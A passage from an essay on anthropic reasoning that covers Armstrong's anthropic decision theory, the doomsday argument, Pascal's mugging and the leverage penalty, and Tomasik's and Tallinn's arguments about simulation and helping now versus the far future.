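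Grace's argument would also be weaker if civilisations could expand without our noticing. We can add a third world to the earlier example, where one planet in a thousand reaches our stage and all of those civilisations expand unnoticed. This world has as many civilisations at our stage as the late-filter world, so SIA favours the two equally. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three worlds would then give us about a 50 per cent chance of expanding. But the expanding civilisations would have to leave planets like ours alone for billions of years, and Hanson thinks competition would make that unlikely.

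The deadline also explains only why our *civilisation* appeared early in the universe. If grabby civilisations fill thousands of galaxies with people, nearly everyone will be born after their own civilisation starts to expand, so being born before then is still surprising under SSA.

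## Bets and choices made by an early observer

Supporters of SSA and SIA haven't persuaded each other, and Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, suggests bypassing the dispute. He asks what people in these situations should do, and thinks they can decide without first agreeing on how probable each history is.

One of his reasons is that the probabilities don't settle the choice. Take the case where heads creates one person and tails creates two, and offer everyone a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Someone who uses SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3, so if she considers only her own coupon, she will pay up to 67p. Someone who uses SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2, but she may also reason that on tails her double will decide exactly as she does, so the purchase will happen twice. She too will then pay up to 67p. If the follower of SIA also counted her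 double's purchase, she would pay up to 80p. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines the general problem of whether people who count only what their own choice causes could adopt beliefs about their location that lead them to the policy that looks best in advance.

### Choosing for everyone in your position

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probabilities, the ones an outsider would give without taking your existence into account. You treat your choice as the choice of everyone in your position who reasons as you do, then pick the option with the best expected result by your own values. He defends this by imagining someone who knows, before the coin toss, that she may wake up as two people. She would want to commit both of them to the policy that looks best to her before the toss. In some versions no such earlier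 person exists, but Armstrong thinks this makes no difference, because if you had forgotten whether she existed, you wouldn't pay to find out before deciding about the coupon.

Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether history will contain one person or 1,000. You know that you are the first. Somebody offers you, and nobody else, a ticket that pays 1 if history is short. If you care about total welfare, the highest price x worth paying is the one at which your expected gain is zero:

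1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 0, so x = 0.50

If you care about average welfare, you divide each gain or loss by the number of people in that history:

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x/1,000 = 0, so x = 1,000/1,001 ≈ 0.999

These prices match the probabilities that SIA and SSA give a short history. But the person who pays 0.999 still gives a short history a probability of 1/2, like everyone else. She pays more because losing the money in a history of 1,000 people would hardly change the average.

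The match also holds when everyone who ever lives gets the same offer without knowing their birth rank. A long history then produces 1,000 losing tickets.

| What the buyer cares about | Highest price if only the first person gets the offer | Highest price if everyone does, without knowing their rank |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Average welfare | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The most a selfish person should pay is harder to determine. If she considers only what the ticket will do for the first person in history, who exists either way, her limit is 0.50. But under the theory, people choose a rule before they know who they are, so her limit depends on whom she counts as herself. Armstrong describes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish person cares about one particular body. That body has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the only one in a short history and the same chance of being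 the first in a long one, so her limit is still 0.50. A psychologically selfish person counts whoever exists in the short history as herself, because that person would have the same mind. She is then sure to win if history is short and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing if it is long, so her rule is to pay up to 0.999. *Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory* describes such rules as contracts that make some selfish people behave as if they cared about the average.

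Real people at our stage of history aren't copies of each other. Armstrong extends the theory to them by using assumptions about how their decisions are related, which come true if everyone involved believes them. Suppose each person in the two-room case has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. They can still assume that they will all decide alike at any price below 67p or above 72p, and if they all assume this, they will decide alike. People who want different things also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and Armstrong leaves that problem open.

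### What happens to the old puzzles

Armstrong tests the doomsday argument with two coupons. One pays if event X happens, which would guarantee humanity's survival. The other pays if Y happens, an equally probable event unrelated to survival. Someone who cares about total welfare values the coupons equally. If each event has a probability of 1/2, and the total number of people is 200 trillion with survival and 200 billion without it, someone who cares about average welfare values the second coupon about 500 times as highly. She prefers it because a payout raises the average more when there are fewer people, though her choice looks as if she expects doom.

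Caring about the average also reproduces SSA's problem with reference classes. If a million aliens exist however the coin lands, and the first person includes them in her average, the most she will pay for the ticket falls from 0.999 to about 0.50. The price she will pay for a bet on the human future therefore depends on how many aliens she thinks exist.

Suppose that in the presumptuous philosopher story, the larger cosmos contains a trillion copies of the philosopher and the smaller one contains only one. If he cares about total welfare, he should bet on the larger cosmos at odds of up to a trillion to one, because a trillion philosophers will win the bet if he is right. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will accept only even odds, which removes the paradox. By Armstrong's own definitions, though, this is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. If he is physically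 selfish, he would accept the same odds as a philosopher who cares about total welfare.

One objection is that a price for a ticket doesn't seem to tell someone who worries about extinction whether it will happen. Armstrong replies that the usual ways of giving a probability meaning fail in these cases. Repeating the two-room experiment 1,000 times creates about 1,500 people. If they all guess heads, the guess is right in about half of the experiments but for only about a third of the people. Betting arguments don't help either, because the fair odds depend on how much each person cares about the others' winnings.

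The reply is convincing for people who don't know which room they are in. It is weaker for the first person in history, because Armstrong's calculation starts by giving a short history a probability of 1/2. If she asks whether anyone will come after her, she could reasonably answer with that same 1/2, as SIA does. A defender of SSA will say that Armstrong has assumed what is in dispute. A commenter on *Anthropic Decision Theory VI*, a forum summary of the theory, describes a choice that depends on this dispute. A disaster within 20 years would kill him, and he asks whether he should do more to prevent it if a version of the doomsday argument predicts it. On Armstrong's approach, he should use the ordinary estimate of the risk, as if he had never heard of the argument.

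### A penalty for large stakes

The first person in history may also be able to influence how long it lasts. If she can raise the chance of the long history from 50 to 51 per cent, she adds about ten expected lives. If the long history contained a trillion trillion people instead of 1,000, the same increase would add ten billion trillion expected lives, and almost any chance of success would outweigh everything else she could do.

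Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, gave an extreme version of this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger says that unless you give him five dollars, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people. You seem to have to pay even though you think he is lying. A standard way of setting priors makes a hypothesis less probable only as its shortest description gets longer, and a few symbols can describe a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. The number of lives he can threaten therefore grows much faster than the probability of his threat shrinks.

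Hanson replied that the improbable part is *your* having so much influence. If N people exist, they can't each have sole control over what happens to all the others. At most a handful can, so the chance that you are one of them is about k/N, where k is some small number. Yudkowsky named this the leverage penalty. It cancels the stakes exactly:

expected number of people affected = k/N × N = k

The penalty resembles the 1/N in SSA, though it counts against large populations only if you would have power over them. If early people decide how long history lasts, and you know you are early, this difference disappears. Dividing the odds of the 1,000-person history by 1,000 reduces the value of the extra one per cent from ten lives to about 0.04. Someone who follows Armstrong and cares about total welfare would not divide the odds this way.

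Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty can stop people from learning. He imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). We could prevent those people from existing by destroying ourselves, so if the equations are true, we have influence over a googolplex of lives. The penalty therefore makes the equations too improbable to believe. No experiment could make them believable, because the chance that the physicist's brain had malfunctioned would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

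He doesn't think the penalty causes this trouble for a future of ordinary astronomical size. If there will be 10^80 centuries of life, and people on Earth before the great change live about 10^11 of them, the chance of being one of those people is 10^-69, about the same as correctly calling 230 coin tosses in a row. What a person sees by looking around a room on Earth is enough evidence to overcome that improbability, provided that hardly anyone elsewhere has the same experience.

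A follower of the penalty can also act on evidence for the mugger's claim without believing the claim. Suppose the mugger opens a fiery gap in the sky, which is a billion times as probable if he is telling the truth. The expected number of lives saved rises from k to about a billion times k, whatever number he named. The follower hands over the five dollars while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, and says that in real life he would conclude that he had set the prior too low.

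*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that penalties on large effects are the most promising way to justify keeping your money, but accepts that they still allow some long-shot gambles. A steeper penalty allows fewer. If the probability of affecting N people fell as 1/√N instead of 1/N, the expected number of people affected would grow as √N, and a mugger could still get your money by naming a large enough number.

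### Helping now if most of your copies are simulated

You can infer from your surroundings that you are an early human only if they aren't being repeated in a vast number of simulations. Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) uses this possibility to reduce the stakes without assuming any penalty. Like Turchin and colleagues, he expects most simulations of our period to be short, so simulated people who try to improve the far future will usually fail because their world has none. They can still help those around them. Tomasik, whose concern is suffering, compares replacing lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer there, with persuading people that simulating whole ecosystems in the future would be wrong.

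He compares the value of aiming at the far future with the value of helping now:

far future / near term = T × D / (E/N + F)

Here E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term, and N is the amount a civilisation will produce in the far future. F is the fraction of that future experience that belongs to simulations of planets at our stage. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of near-term experience, since future experience may be more intense and easier to control. D is a discount for the difficulty of having a lasting effect. Tomasik sets T at 10,000, and sets D at one in 1,000 partly because later generations may undo what we do. In the table, E/N is 10^-30.

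| F, the fraction spent on simulating planets like ours | How many times better it is to aim at the far future |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^31 |
| 10^-15 | 10^16 |
| 10^-6 (Tomasik's figure) | 10^7 |
| 1 | 10 |

A larger future no longer raises the ratio without limit, because it also contains more simulated copies of you, whose efforts to influence the far future fail. On Tomasik's figures, the far future is still ten million times as important. The last row shows that, with his T and D, the far future would matter more even if civilisations simulated only planets like ours. Helping now matters more only if T × D is smaller than F, for example if future experience matters no more than ours (T = 1) and one per cent of it is in such simulations.

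Tomasik gets the same formula from SSA and from Armstrong's idea of choosing for all your copies, but the two agree only if you know F. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that F is one in a million and a 99 per cent chance that it is zero. Someone who thinks of herself as one person is then 99 per cent confident that she isn't simulated, and the ratio stays near 10^31. Someone who adds up the effects of all her copies must count the enormous number of them that exist in the 1 per cent case, and the ratio drops to 10^9. Tomasik prefers the second method, so his conclusion needs only a modest chance that anyone runs these simulations, but it won't persuade someone who uses the first.

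### Acting as if the world is real

Tallinn thinks most people living just before a singularity are simulated, but he ended his 2012 talk with two reasons to behave as if we weren't. The first is that simulators presumably care about the results, so what we do can affect their world. That is a reason to think our actions matter, but we can't use it to choose between actions because we don't know what the simulators want to find out.

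For his second reason, Tomasik quoted the scientist and entrepreneur Michael Vassar, who said that a man who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if he knows that most people who think so are in mental institutions, because his actions matter a lot if he is right. This works only if the stakes are large enough to make up for the odds, which they are by Tomasik's figures. The chance of being unsimulated is about 10^-24, but aiming at the far future is 10^31 times as valuable for anyone who is unsimulated. Multiplying the two gives the same factor of ten million.

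Tallinn adds that some of our copies are in the physical universe and can only do what we do, so it would be crazy to abandon them by acting as if the world were about to end. But the simulated copies also do what we do, so Tomasik gives extra weight to helping now.

Some actions are dangerous only if the world is simulated, and a person who always acted as if it were real would ignore the danger. Greene argues that anyone deciding whether to create simulations should consider the risk that doing so will cause our simulators to end our world. He thinks this risk is a reason to doubt that creating simulations would do more good than harm, and he applies a similar analysis to physics experiments designed to reveal whether we are simulated. Even a one in a billion chance that such an experiment would end the world amounts to about eight expected deaths among people alive now.
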